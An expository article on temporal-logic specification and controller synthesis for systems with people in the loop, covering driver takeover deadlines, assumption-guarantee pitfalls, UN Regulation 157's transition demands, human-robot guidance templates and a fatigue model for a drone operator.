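# Specification languages for systems with people in the loop

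## How temporal logic states a requirement, and what it assumes about people

A specification language is a notation for stating what a system must do, precisely enough for a computer to check. Engineers write the requirement, or specification, as a formula and describe the system as a mathematical model. In model checking, a program searches every behaviour of the model for one that breaks the formula. Synthesis is more ambitious, because the program builds a controller that obeys the formula. Both methods cover every case in the model, which testing cannot do, but their results are only as reliable as the model.

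The most common specification languages are temporal logics, which add words for time, such as "always" and "until", to ordinary logic. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using them to specify computer programs. They suit programs well because the designer of a program knows every state it can be in and sets every move it makes. With an autopilot, a drone with a remote operator, a robot that helps a patient get dressed, or a car that sometimes hands the wheel back to its driver, part of what happens is up to a person, whose actions the designer does not set. In the research poster *Provably Correct Shared Control for Human-Embedded Autonomous Systems*, Topcu asks, "What does it mean to be provably correct in human-embedded autonomous systems"?

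### Always, eventually, until

The basic temporal logic is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the light is green" or "the robot is in the kitchen." A run of the system is a sequence of moments, each with a list of the propositions that are true at that moment, and an LTL formula is true or false of the run as a whole.

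The operator $G$, for "globally", means "always", so $G\,\neg(\text{green}_1 \wedge \text{green}_2)$ means that two crossing traffic lights are never green together. $F$, for "future", means "eventually", so $F\,\text{charger}$ means that the robot reaches its charger at some point. $U$ means "until", so $(\neg\text{junction})\;U\;\text{green}$ means that the car stays out of the junction until the light turns green, and also that the light does eventually turn green. Engineers nest these operators. For example, $G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{response})$ means that a response follows every request. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) presents this formula as one of the standard patterns for robots.

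*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example of what the method can catch. The engineers of Alice, a driverless car that the California Institute of Technology built for the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition, wrote seven LTL requirements for the software that handled emergency-stop commands. One was that a "pause" command must eventually put the car in its paused state. The model checker found a run that broke the requirements. If a "pause" arrived while the software was halfway through a cycle, and a "run" arrived straight after it, the software never processed the pause and the car did not stop. The fault was entirely in the software, and the engineers fixed it there by storing commands in a queue and processing them one by one.

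LTL does not measure time, so a response that comes a year late still counts as a response. Signal temporal logic (STL) works on measured quantities such as distance and speed, and it attaches time windows to the operators, so that $F_{[0,10]}$ means "within the next 10 seconds". STL can also measure how well a run satisfies a formula. If a robot must always keep at least 2 metres from people and its closest approach in a run was 2.5 metres, the run satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.5 metres, which engineers call its robustness. However, in general, no algorithm can settle every STL question about a model, whereas an algorithm can always do so for LTL on finite models.

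PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) can require an event to have at least, or at most, a given probability. The formula $P_{\geq 0.95}(F_{\leq 10}\,\text{control})$ means that, with probability at least 0.95, the driver has control within 10 steps. The underlying model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the controller picks an action at each step and chance determines the result. For example, a car may choose to alert its driver with a chime or by shaking the seat. The model treats whether the driver looks up as random, and the modeller has to supply the probabilities, which depend on the current state and the alert.

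### Assumptions and guarantees

A controller also has to cope with surroundings it does not govern. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that must turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The driverless car must eventually complete the turn, and it must never occupy the shared patch of road at the same time as the other car. If the oncoming car may do anything, it may drive onto the shared patch and stay there for good, and then no controller can meet both requirements. A specification is realisable when some controller can meet it whatever the surroundings do within the assumptions, so this one is unrealisable. Adding the assumption that the oncoming car always clears the junction eventually makes it realisable, because the driverless car can wait for the other car to pass before turning.

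The full specification has the form *assumption → guarantee*. The assumption states what the designer expects of the surroundings, and the guarantee states what the system must do if the assumption holds. A synthesis algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings try to break the guarantee, and the system must satisfy the specification whatever they do. For unrestricted LTL, the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For a restricted family of formulas called GR(1), it grows with the cube of the number of states, which is manageable, but every new variable multiplies the number of states. Adding a driver's alertness on a five-point scale makes the model five times as large and the computation up to 125 times as long.

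Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, observed that first specifications are often unrealisable, commonly because their assumptions about the environment are incomplete. They gave an algorithm that computes an assumption, as weak as possible, that makes the specification realisable. It starts by deleting a minimal set of the environment's possible moves. If the environment is another circuit, an engineer can check whether that circuit ever makes a deleted move, but if it includes a person, the deleted move is something the designer has decided people will not do.

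### Ten seconds to take the wheel

The maker of a partly automated car might well want the driver to have control within 10 seconds of every takeover request. This requirement is short when written in signal temporal logic (STL).

$$G(\text{ask} \rightarrow F_{[0,10]}\,\text{control})$$

Translating the requirement into a formula involves deciding which sensor reading makes "control" true. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers, the moments when a person takes control from the automation, and found two definitions of when manual driving begins. One is physical readiness, such as hands back on the wheel. The other is the first deliberate input, which researchers generally detect as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10%. The same takeover can satisfy the formula under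 the first definition and violate it under the second.

If the formula is a guarantee, the car can satisfy it by never asking the driver to take control. A synthesis tool may well return that controller, so the designer adds a requirement that the car ask whenever it reaches the limits of what it can handle. The specification is then unrealisable, meaning that no controller can satisfy it. The guarantee must hold for every possible behaviour of the driver, including never taking control. A louder chime might make a real driver more likely to respond, but the specification would still be unrealisable.

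So the designer moves the formula to the other side of the arrow:

$$G(\text{ask} \rightarrow F_{[0,10]}\,\text{control}) \;\rightarrow\; G\,\neg\text{crash}$$

One possible requirement is that if the driver always has control within 10 seconds of a request, the car never crashes. A controller that meets it may well exist. But an implication is true whenever its first half is false, so if the driver takes 11 seconds even once, the requirement is met for the entire run, even if the car crashes.

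| | The car never crashes | The car crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The driver always has control within 10 seconds | specification satisfied | specification violated |
| The driver is late at least once | specification satisfied | specification satisfied |

The problem is the bottom right-hand cell, where the driver is late, the car hits a barrier, and the specification still holds. The order of events does not matter, because the implication covers the whole run: the specification holds despite a crash in January if the driver responds late in March. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) draws the same table for synthesis in general. It gives the example of a flight control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If that assumption fails, the system can stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification.

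Bloem and colleagues argue that the implication captures what "correct" means, but that correctness is a very incomplete account of a good system. A good system would also keep meeting its guarantees as well as it could after an assumption failed, keep trying where success was uncertain, and help its surroundings keep the assumption in the first place. Some methods partly address these problems. GR(1) synthesis interprets the implication more strictly, so that the system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the surroundings break a safety assumption, which rules out the January crash. Other methods tolerate a fixed number of violations if the system has enough time to recover between them. To tolerate even one late takeover, the car must be able to stay safe for a while without the driver, which takeover rules for cars address directly. Bloem and colleagues also advise scepticism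 about any assumption that concerns a component whose work a human operator does.

### One number for many drivers

Why choose 10 seconds? Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72. Individual times vary more than these means. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. For this reason, they argued that researchers should report the whole distribution.

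A formula sets one time allowance for all drivers. If it is 10 seconds, the slowest drivers break the assumption. If it is 26 seconds, the assumption holds for every driver in that study, but the car must predict its own limits 26 seconds ahead, which is nearly 870 metres of road at 120 kilometres an hour. Liang and colleagues concluded that outcomes improve as the time allowed exceeds what the driver needs but worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long, and that no fixed allowance can accommodate the variation.

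PCTL can allow for late drivers by attaching a probability to a deadline, but that probability doesn't show how lateness is distributed among them. "Within 10 seconds with probability 0.95" fits a population in which every driver is late one time in twenty, and also one in which one driver in twenty is late every time. In the second population, the car is never safe for the drivers who are always late. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that engineers can reasonably use one model for all robots of a given type, but there is no model of a "typical" human. A modeller could divide drivers into quick and slow groups with different probabilities, but the car would then have to know which group its driver belongs to.

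### Workload, situation awareness and trust

More generally, how a person responds depends on conditions inside the person. Human factors, the discipline that studies people working with machines, has names for several of these conditions. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, treat them as hidden states, variables that help predict what an operator will do but that no sensor measures directly. Some critics dispute that these concepts are scientific. Wang and Pinto, who work in aerospace research, find them useful for engineering but concede that they are hard to define precisely.

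Workload is the mental resources a person's tasks demand relative to those the person has, though no formal definition is generally accepted. Under the prevailing theory, these resources fall into separate pools by sense (such as sight or hearing), stage (perceiving, processing or acting) and kind of material (spatial or verbal), and overloading any one pool is enough to degrade performance. Task load, by contrast, is the countable demands, such as the number and timing of tasks. Six aircraft on a radar screen are the same task load for a trainee and a veteran, but a much higher workload for the trainee.

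Researchers measure workload by performance on the main task or a second one; by operators' ratings of their own workload, often on a NASA questionnaire called the TLX; and by heart rate, brain activity or pupil size. Ratings are the most common method. The three kinds of measure often disagree. An operator can keep performance steady on a harder task by trying harder, and one with too little to do can perform worse out of boredom. A specification such as "workload always stays below 7" therefore means little unless it names the instrument, because the same control-room shift may pass on one instrument and fail on another.

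The engineer Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as "knowing what is going on around you", which implies knowing which parts matter. It has three levels. A pilot perceives that the altitude reading is falling, comprehends that the aircraft is descending when it should be level, and projects how long that can go on. Situation awareness is separate from deciding well, and operators with excellent awareness do make poor decisions. The best-known test freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and questions the operator on all three levels, so it can't be run in a moving car.

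Trust is a person's expectation that the automation will do its job, which affects whether they rely on it. Researchers ask about it in questionnaires or infer it from behaviour, such as how often an operator steps in or switches the automation off. Neither method measures trust directly. For example, a driver may leave the car alone because they trust it or because they are looking at a phone.

LTL can contain a proposition like "the driver trusts the car", but standard synthesis assumes the controller can see whether each proposition is true. Partially observable MDPs relax this assumption by having the controller work from a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible values of the hidden state. Tumova and colleagues describe synthesis from LTL for such models as especially computationally demanding. Topcu's poster illustrates how performance can drop when a person's state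 is estimated poorly. In its example, a rider steers a wheelchair through brain signals, and a classifier estimates the rider's intention, which is the hidden state. With classifier noise between 0 and 0.1, the chair completed its task 90% of the time, in about 28 seconds. With noise between 0.4 and 0.8, it succeeded 57% of the time and took 78 seconds. The poster listed a study with human users as future work.

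### The twentieth false alarm

The takeover formula applies identically to every request, but drivers' responses depend on their experience with earlier ones. If a car asks for help twenty times in a month, and nineteen of the hazards vanish before the driver has done anything, the driver may not take over within 10 seconds the next time. Liang and colleagues cite research showing that drivers may mistake a genuine request for a false alarm if it comes very early, and may then decide not to respond. Wang and Pinto describe experiments with an automatic process controller in which temporary errors reduced operators' trust, although the errors had no long-run effect on the plant. Familiarity can also lead people to rely too much on a machine. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people grow less cautious with machines they know, cut corners, and give less input as their trust grows.

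A designer can write some of the driver's experience with false alarms into the assumption. It might become "if at most three of the last ten requests were false alarms, the driver has control within 10 seconds", though someone has to find out whether three is the right number. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the modeller has to include a record of recent false alarms in the state, which makes the model larger.

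This misfit is serious because the system's own behavior can now determine whether its assumption holds. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one. A car that raises false alarms until its driver ignores them does much the same, and if the specification is a plain implication, it then requires nothing more of the car. Designers can check for this problem by swapping the roles in the game and asking whether the environment can keep the assumption true whatever the system does. The takeover formula passes because the driver in the model can always grab the wheel in time. But the model leaves out any effect of nineteen false alarms on the driver's response to the next request, so the check cannot detect it.

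### Where to put the person

Researchers building formal models of people have mostly avoided these difficulties. Wang and Pinto compared twelve models, or families of models, built for the formal analysis of human operators. Five handled timing, and three could be used to reason about what a person knows or believes. Only one, a model of operators' tasks and errors, could be used to answer questions about probability, and it did not cover belief. Two of the twelve concerned workload and none concerned trust. Simulation models handle chance much better because a simulator can draw random outcomes thousands of times, but a simulation samples only some of the possible runs, while a proof covers all of them.

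In 2020 Kress-Gazit and colleagues found "very few examples of formal specifications" in human-robot interaction. The exceptions included LTL rules for social norms and an STL description of how a robot should hand someone an object. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also listed how to write a requirement about trust as an open problem. A robot must be safe and also look safe to the person beside it, and they argued that this kind of trust goes beyond the usual requirements that "nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens". For *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues collected 361 informal requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. They remarked that the existing formal patterns for robot missions "do not capture the human". One of their categories covers systems that detect an operator's fatigue and adjust operations accordingly.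 Such a requirement is easy to write in English, but it assumes that the system has a fatigue sensor.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues still argue for formalising. An engineer who has to write down what the driver will do can at least see where the guarantee stops holding, and design for that point. The question is where in the mathematics to represent the driver.

A designer can account for the driver in the assumptions, the model or the specification language. Assuming something about the driver's timing or behaviour adds little computation, but the whole result then depends on whether real drivers behave that way. The designer can instead model the driver as an MDP with states such as alert and tired, and with transition probabilities taken from experiments. The controller can then plan for the probability that the driver responds late, but the state space is larger and the designer needs data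 on people like those who will drive the car. The third option is to add operators to the language for what a person knows, believes or trusts. A designer could then require that the car never hands over control unless the driver knows that it is about to. LTL, STL and PCTL have no operator for "knows", and whoever adds one must define it so that a computer can work out, at every moment of the drive, whether it is true.

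## A car that must hand control back to its driver

The simplest mathematical model of a driver is a single number, the time the driver needs to respond. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) uses this number to synthesize a controller for a specification that no controller can meet alone, because other traffic can always cause a violation. The controller drives until the traffic makes a move that could end in failure, and then calls the driver early enough to respond.

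The design has three parts. An automatic controller drives the car. An advisory controller monitors the traffic and sets a signal called *auto*, which is true while the automatic controller may drive and false when the driver must take over. The third part is the driver, who can take control at any moment, for example by pressing a pedal. The driver's inputs then replace the automatic controller's, and the model does not restrict what the driver does after that.

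### Four criteria and one number

In 2013 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, described a level of automation at which the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver remains available for occasional control, "but with sufficiently comfortable transition time". Li and colleagues turned this description into four criteria.

The controller must be *monitoring*, basing its decision to call the driver only on what has already happened. It must be *minimally intervening*, calling the driver as seldom and for as short a time as it can. It must be *prescient*, calling the driver at least T steps before any state that breaks the specification, where T is a whole number that stands for the driver's response time. It must also be *conditionally correct*, so that the car never fails while *auto* is true, or for another T − 1 steps after *auto* turns false, by which time Li and colleagues assume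 that the driver has taken over or is about to.

The last criterion is easy to write in temporal logic, if "ask" is true at the step when *auto* turns false and the time window counts steps:

$$G(\text{ask} \rightarrow G_{[0,\,T-1]}\,\neg\text{failure})$$

The takeover formula discussed earlier, $G(\text{ask} \rightarrow F_{[0,10]}\,\text{control})$, set a deadline that only the driver could meet. Here the driver's response time instead determines how long the car must stay safe after asking, and a controller can guarantee that it does.

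### From a lost game to a list of warnings

When a specification is unrealisable, the surroundings have a winning strategy in the synthesis game. The algorithm of Li and colleagues extracts this strategy, called a counterstrategy, and represents it as a graph whose nodes are situations on the road. An arrow runs from one situation to another if the strategy's next move for the traffic, followed by some legal reply from the car, turns the first into the second.

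A node counts as a failure if the next traffic move leaves the car without a legal response, or if the node belongs to a loop in which no single step breaks a rule but the car never reaches something it has to reach. Li and colleagues give an example of such a loop with two signals, x and y. One rule forbids the system to switch y on while x is off, and another requires y to come on again and again. The environment can make the system fail by leaving x off forever. The algorithm replaces each such loop with a single failing node, so the resulting graph has no cycles.

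Next it applies the response time. It deletes every node from which failure is at most T − 1 steps away, since a call from there would come too late. It then has to cut every path that still leads from the start towards the deleted region, and each arrow it cuts will become a reason to call the driver. To choose among the possible cuts, it gives each arrow a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{penalty} \times \text{distance to failure}}{\text{number of legal traffic moves}}$$

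The distance is the number of steps on the shortest path to a failure, and the designer sets the penalty. Li and colleagues assume for simplicity that the traffic picks each of its legal moves with equal probability, so dividing by the number of moves accounts for the likelihood of a given move. Multiplying by the distance accounts for the driver's effort, because a driver who takes over long before the danger has longer to drive. The weight is roughly the expected burden of that warning. Finding the set of arrows with the lowest total weight that separates the start from failure is a minimum-cut problem, which fast standard algorithms can solve. Building the graph takes more computation because the program has to list it node by node, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation.

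Each arrow in the cut becomes a condition of the form $G(a \rightarrow \neg X\,b)$, where $X$ means "at the next step". It requires that whenever the cars are in arrangement *a*, the traffic does not next make move *b*. The algorithm adds these conditions to the assumptions, which makes the specification realisable, and ordinary synthesis then produces the automatic controller. The advisory controller is a small monitor that checks each traffic move against these conditions and sets *auto* to false at the first violation.

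Chatterjee and colleagues had also repaired specifications by deleting moves that the surroundings could make. Li and colleagues also have the car call the driver, while it still has T steps left, if the traffic makes a deleted move.

### Losing sight of the car ahead

The worked example is a two-lane road divided into squares, five to a lane. Car A, the automated one, has to follow car B, which means always being able to move to a square from which it can see B. It sees two squares ahead unless something blocks the view. A and a third car, C, can each move two squares in a step, but B can move only one. At the start, A is directly behind B, and C is in the other lane, one square behind A. No controller can guarantee that A keeps B in sight, because C can pull in between them.

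With T = 1, the algorithm returns three conditions, all about the first move from the starting arrangement. The car calls the driver if B moves forward one square and C moves forward two, if B stays where it is and C draws level with A, or if B stays where it is and C draws level with B.

All three are ordinary events on a busy road. When a car comes up in the next lane, it usually just drives past. The failure that the warnings guard against is also mild, since A loses sight of the car it was following but doesn't crash. The specification also forbids collisions, but the method treats every broken guarantee alike. A designer who wanted earlier warnings for the dangerous ones would have to add that, for example by using separate values of T for different guarantees. Li and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They computed controllers but did not test them with drivers.

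### How long is T?

T counts steps, so its duration in seconds depends on the step length, which the designer chooses. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. If a step lasts half a second, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds requires T = 5, and one who needs 6 seconds requires T = 12.

The car-following example cannot provide even T = 2. One move from the start, the traffic can reach an arrangement from which C can force A to lose B at the next step, and the paper's definitions already count that arrangement as a failure. With T = 2 the algorithm deletes every node within one step of failure, including the starting node. Li and colleagues' theorem that the method meets all four criteria holds only if every failing node is at least T steps from the start. For T = 12 the designer would need a starting arrangement from which no legal behaviour of the traffic could cause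 a failure within six seconds. Such arrangements are easy to find on an empty road but may be rare in dense traffic, and a system that switches on only when one occurs would then be off for much of the journey.

A large T also makes more of the warnings unnecessary. Suppose that at every step the traffic has three equally likely legal moves and only one leads towards failure. A warning given one bad move before failure is justified one time in three. With five bad moves still needed, it is justified one time in 243, and with twelve, about one time in half a million. Real traffic is less random than this, but the trend is clear, and Li and colleagues also observe in general terms that a state far from failure is less likely to cause one. Drivers who get many needless warnings may respond more slowly to the next, but T stays the same.

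The weights, by contrast, favour late calls. Suppose a single path runs from the start to failure, with a penalty of 0.1 and two legal traffic moves at each node. A cut 12 steps before failure has a weight of 0.1 × 12 / 2 = 0.6, and a cut 6 steps before has a weight of 0.3. The cut with the lowest weight is always the latest one that the deletion has left, so the driver gets little or no more than the minimum notice. An early cut can have a lower total weight only where the path later branches. If it splits into three, one early cut at 0.6 is better than three later cuts at 0.3 each, which total 0.9. Any safety margin therefore has to be included in T, because the optimisation will not add one.

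### What drivers do with the time

Li and colleagues cite reaction times from a 1982 report, published long before cars could steer themselves while the driver did something else. A driver who has stopped driving also has to put something down, look up and work out what is happening. Liang and colleagues quote an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. With half-second steps, covering that average requires T = 6, and covering the slowest study mean, 19.79 seconds, requires T = 40.

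These figures are averages, so they hide the slowest drivers. In their lecture slides on the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out that the participants knew they were in an experiment. The analysis also measured how quickly people took over, but not how well they drove afterwards. Liang and colleagues add that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, where much of this research takes place. In one set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

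Takeover time also depends on how much notice the driver gets. Zhang and colleagues found shorter takeover times when the situation was more urgent, when the request came as a sound or a vibration rather than only as a light, and when the driver had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Takeover times were longer when drivers were using handheld devices or doing tasks that occupied their eyes. They were also longer when drivers had a longer time budget, meaning more time between the request and the danger. So a designer can't measure drivers who have 3 seconds' notice, find that they respond in 2.5, and conclude that T = 5 is enough for drivers who have 6 seconds. The designer needs a value of T such that drivers given T seconds' notice respond within T seconds, but the synthesis problem treats T as a constant that has already been measured.

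Researchers also disagree on the best amount of notice. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites one experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice but most safely with 7, another in which 6 seconds gave the best reactions overall, and a third in which situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. The recommendations range from T = 12 to T = 60 in half-second steps.

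Some cars give the driver far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road-vehicle tests in which the automation could not handle the situation and the car drifted out of its lane. On average, one car requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. With half-second steps, both are about T = 1, the value in the car-following example.

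Li and colleagues allow T to differ between drivers, but the algorithm uses T before the drive begins, to decide which nodes to delete, so it cannot lengthen T when the driver picks up a phone. Sadigh, a co-author of the paper, points out in the doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017) that the same driver's attention also varies. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget that adds a buffer to the predicted takeover time for this driver at this moment. A designer could approximate it by computing several advisory controllers in advance, say for T = 6, 12 and 20, and switching between them as the prediction changes, though nobody has yet shown that the guarantees would still hold after switching. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, found that existing methods fall short on individual differences such as driving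 experience and cognitive ability, and a budget meant to fit each driver depends most on predicting these well.

### When nobody answers

The theorem covers the car up to the call and for T − 1 steps afterwards. If the driver has fallen asleep and never responds, the specification allows the car to do anything once those steps have passed. Choosing a better value of T would not change this.

The United Nations regulates this case in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed at up to 130 kilometres an hour on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it.

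When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues what the regulation calls a "transition demand", using a light and also a sound or a vibration. It must keep driving in the meantime. The warning must escalate within 4 seconds and must then include a vibration unless the car is standing still. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It may start the manoeuvre immediately only after a severe failure of the car or the system. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can take over at any time during the manoeuvre.

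For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as the exit where the driver leaves the motorway, the regulation adds that the demand must come early enough for the car to reach a standstill before the event if the driver does nothing. In temporal logic:

$$G\big(\text{ask} \rightarrow (\neg\text{event}\;\,U\;(\text{control} \vee \text{standstill}))\big)$$

After every demand, the car does not reach the event until either the driver has control or the car has stopped. The driver can make the right-hand side true by taking over, and if the driver does not, the car has to make it true by stopping. Nothing in the formula obliges the driver to do anything. The 10 seconds belong to a second formula, in which "ask" marks the moment the demand begins:

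$$G\big(\text{ask} \rightarrow G_{[0,10)}\,(\text{stopping} \rightarrow \text{severe failure})\big)$$

For the first 10 seconds, the car may begin its stopping manoeuvre only if there is a severe failure. The takeover formula used the same 10 seconds as the driver's deadline, but here they restrict the car. A driver who takes 11 seconds breaks neither formula.

| Form of the requirement | Driver takes control after 11 seconds | Driver never takes control |
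|---|---|---|
| If the driver always has control within 10 seconds, the car never crashes | Nothing required of the car | Nothing required of the car |
| Li and colleagues, T = 12 half-second steps | Car avoids failure for 5.5 seconds after the call | Car avoids failure for 5.5 seconds after the call |
| United Nations regulation, event known in advance | Car keeps driving, and may have begun to stop | Car stops before the event |

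At 130 kilometres an hour, a car that holds its speed for 10 seconds covers 361 metres, and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 163. The car must therefore issue the takeover demand at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds (38 half-second steps), before the event. The car may shorten this distance by slowing down during the 10 seconds. A map can give this much notice of a motorway exit, but not of a load that has just fallen off a lorry.

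For unforeseen events such as fallen loads, roadworks or missing lane markings, the regulation requires only that the system issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. Safety then depends on a separate rule that the car must be able to stop behind a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. The 10 seconds are also only a minimum. The text sets no latest time for the manoeuvre to begin after an unforeseen event, so a formula for that case can require the car to stop eventually, but the regulation gives no time limit to put in it.

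Stopping is the less dangerous option, but it still carries risk. A car that cannot change lanes during the manoeuvre stops in its own lane, and the regulation limits such cars to 60 kilometres an hour. The regulation requires the greatest reduction in risk achievable in the circumstances, which is much looser than $G\,\neg\text{crash}$.

The regulation also has to define "control", and its definition is stricter than either one Liang and colleagues found in research. During a demand, a hand on the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road ahead. Overriding the system by steering, braking or accelerating also counts as taking control, provided the driver is holding the wheel. Between demands, the car monitors whether the driver could respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless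 it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. When it judges the driver unavailable, it warns them, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. The car therefore checks part of the assumption about the driver, although a person who blinks and moves their head may still be slow to take over.

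In June 2026 the same United Nations forum adopted rules that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A formula like the ones above would therefore be part of a manufacturer's safety case rather than a test that a regulator runs.

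Negotiators are still arguing about the handover. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC, a European road safety body, proposed amendments, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, under which the system would reduce its control gradually during a handover. It would call off the handover if the driver is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out, and could take back full control if nobody is controlling the car safely. Li and colleagues rejected taking back control in 2014, arguing that overriding the driver is unsafe when the car's model of its surroundings is incomplete. For example, the car might classify a driver who swerves around debris that its sensors missed as having lost control. The proposal addresses the opposite case, in which a driver grabs the wheel without understanding the situation. Which case is more common is an empirical question that temporal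 logic cannot settle.

### Asking a person for help less often

Work in robotics has further developed the second criterion, minimal intervention. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to plan for a robot that works beside a person whose goal it does not know. Li and colleagues' controller calls the driver when the traffic departs from what it can handle, whereas this robot first changes its own plan and guides the person only if their behaviour keeps blocking every plan it has.

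From the robot's LTL task, their algorithm computes two *strategy templates*, one for the robot and one for the person. A template is a set of rules that many different strategies satisfy. It lists actions to avoid, actions to take only a finite number of times, and groups of actions from which the player must keep choosing if the same situation keeps recurring. The robot picks at random among the actions its template allows, so if one approach stalls, it will try another when the situation recurs. It also tracks how often the person departs from the person's template, and asks for a specific move when that frequency passes a threshold set by the designer. It always warns about actions that would make its task impossible.

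In one demonstration, a robot arm and a person took turns placing blocks on a three-by-three board. The robot had to keep returning to arrangements with at least four filled cells and no two of them adjacent, while the person wanted to fill a diagonal. If the robot followed a fixed plan, the two could block each other forever. This robot can switch to an arrangement that contains the diagonal, which serves both goals. Computing the templates took 6 seconds for this model, which had about 7,000 states, and 3 minutes for a cooking game with about 68,000 states.

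The proof shows that the robot completes its task as long as the person follows the person's template. As in the takeover problem, this assumes something about a human being, but the assumption is much weaker than "always responds within 10 seconds", because the template permits any behaviour that leaves the robot a way to succeed. It is workable here for two reasons. First, the players take turns, so the model has no late responses and needs no T. Second, the robot's task is to reach a good arrangement again and again, so a person who ignores its advice only delays it, unless they take a forbidden action. Neither reason applies to a car 500 metres from the end of its permitted road, so the car also needs a fallback such as stopping.

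In the cooking game, when the robot's recipe called for three onions and its partner's for two, a threshold of 0.07 led them to take turns, and each got its own soup about half the time. With higher thresholds, the robot tolerated more and got fewer of its own soups. When both wanted three onions, the robot adapted and never had to give advice. When the recipes differed but one soup could satisfy both, frequent advice raised the share of soups that satisfied both to as much as 95%. A program played the human partner throughout, so these figures show how the threshold works but don't measure how often a real person would take the robot's advice.

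## A drone operator whose accuracy falls with fatigue

A single response time cannot represent a person whose performance declines over a shift. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) combines a small probabilistic model of a drone operator who tires with a model of the drone, and leaves the specification language unchanged. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016) extends the work with a detailed mission case study.

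The drone watches a road network and photographs six waypoints on it. In practice such a mission takes at least two people, one to fly the drone and one to steer its sensor and interpret the pictures. Here, software does most of the flying and one remote operator steers the sensor. The operator also decides whether the drone circles a waypoint again for a better picture, and which road it takes out of three of the waypoints, called checkpoints. Some roads cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

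### Proficiency, workload and a counter

At each waypoint the operator tries to capture a good picture. If the picture is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again; otherwise the drone flies on.

The chance of a good picture depends on the operator's workload, which the model sets to low or high with equal probability at every attempt. An operator might start with an accuracy of 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high, and a more proficient operator has higher values for both. A counter, k, records how many sensor tasks the operator has done since the mission began. Once k reaches a threshold N, the operator counts as tired, and the model multiplies both accuracies by a discount factor f:

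$$p(k) = \begin{cases} p(0) & \text{if } k < N \\ f \cdot p(0) & \text{if } k \geq N \end{cases}$$

With f = 0.7, an accuracy of 0.9 drops to 0.63 and stays there, because the model has no rest breaks.

Feng and colleagues took these trends from human factors research, in which errors tend to rise with stress and fall with proficiency. They also cite a study in which people watching for signals began to respond less often after as little as three minutes, and their response rates levelled off at 70–80% of the initial values.

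The drone's model is an MDP with 63 states: the six waypoints, eight angles of approach around each, and nine points along the roads. Feng and colleagues combined it with the operator's model by running the two in parallel and synchronising them on two shared actions, "loiter" and "fly". When the operator rejects a picture, both models take the loiter step. The combined model has around 60,000 states, each recording where the drone is and how many tasks the operator has done.

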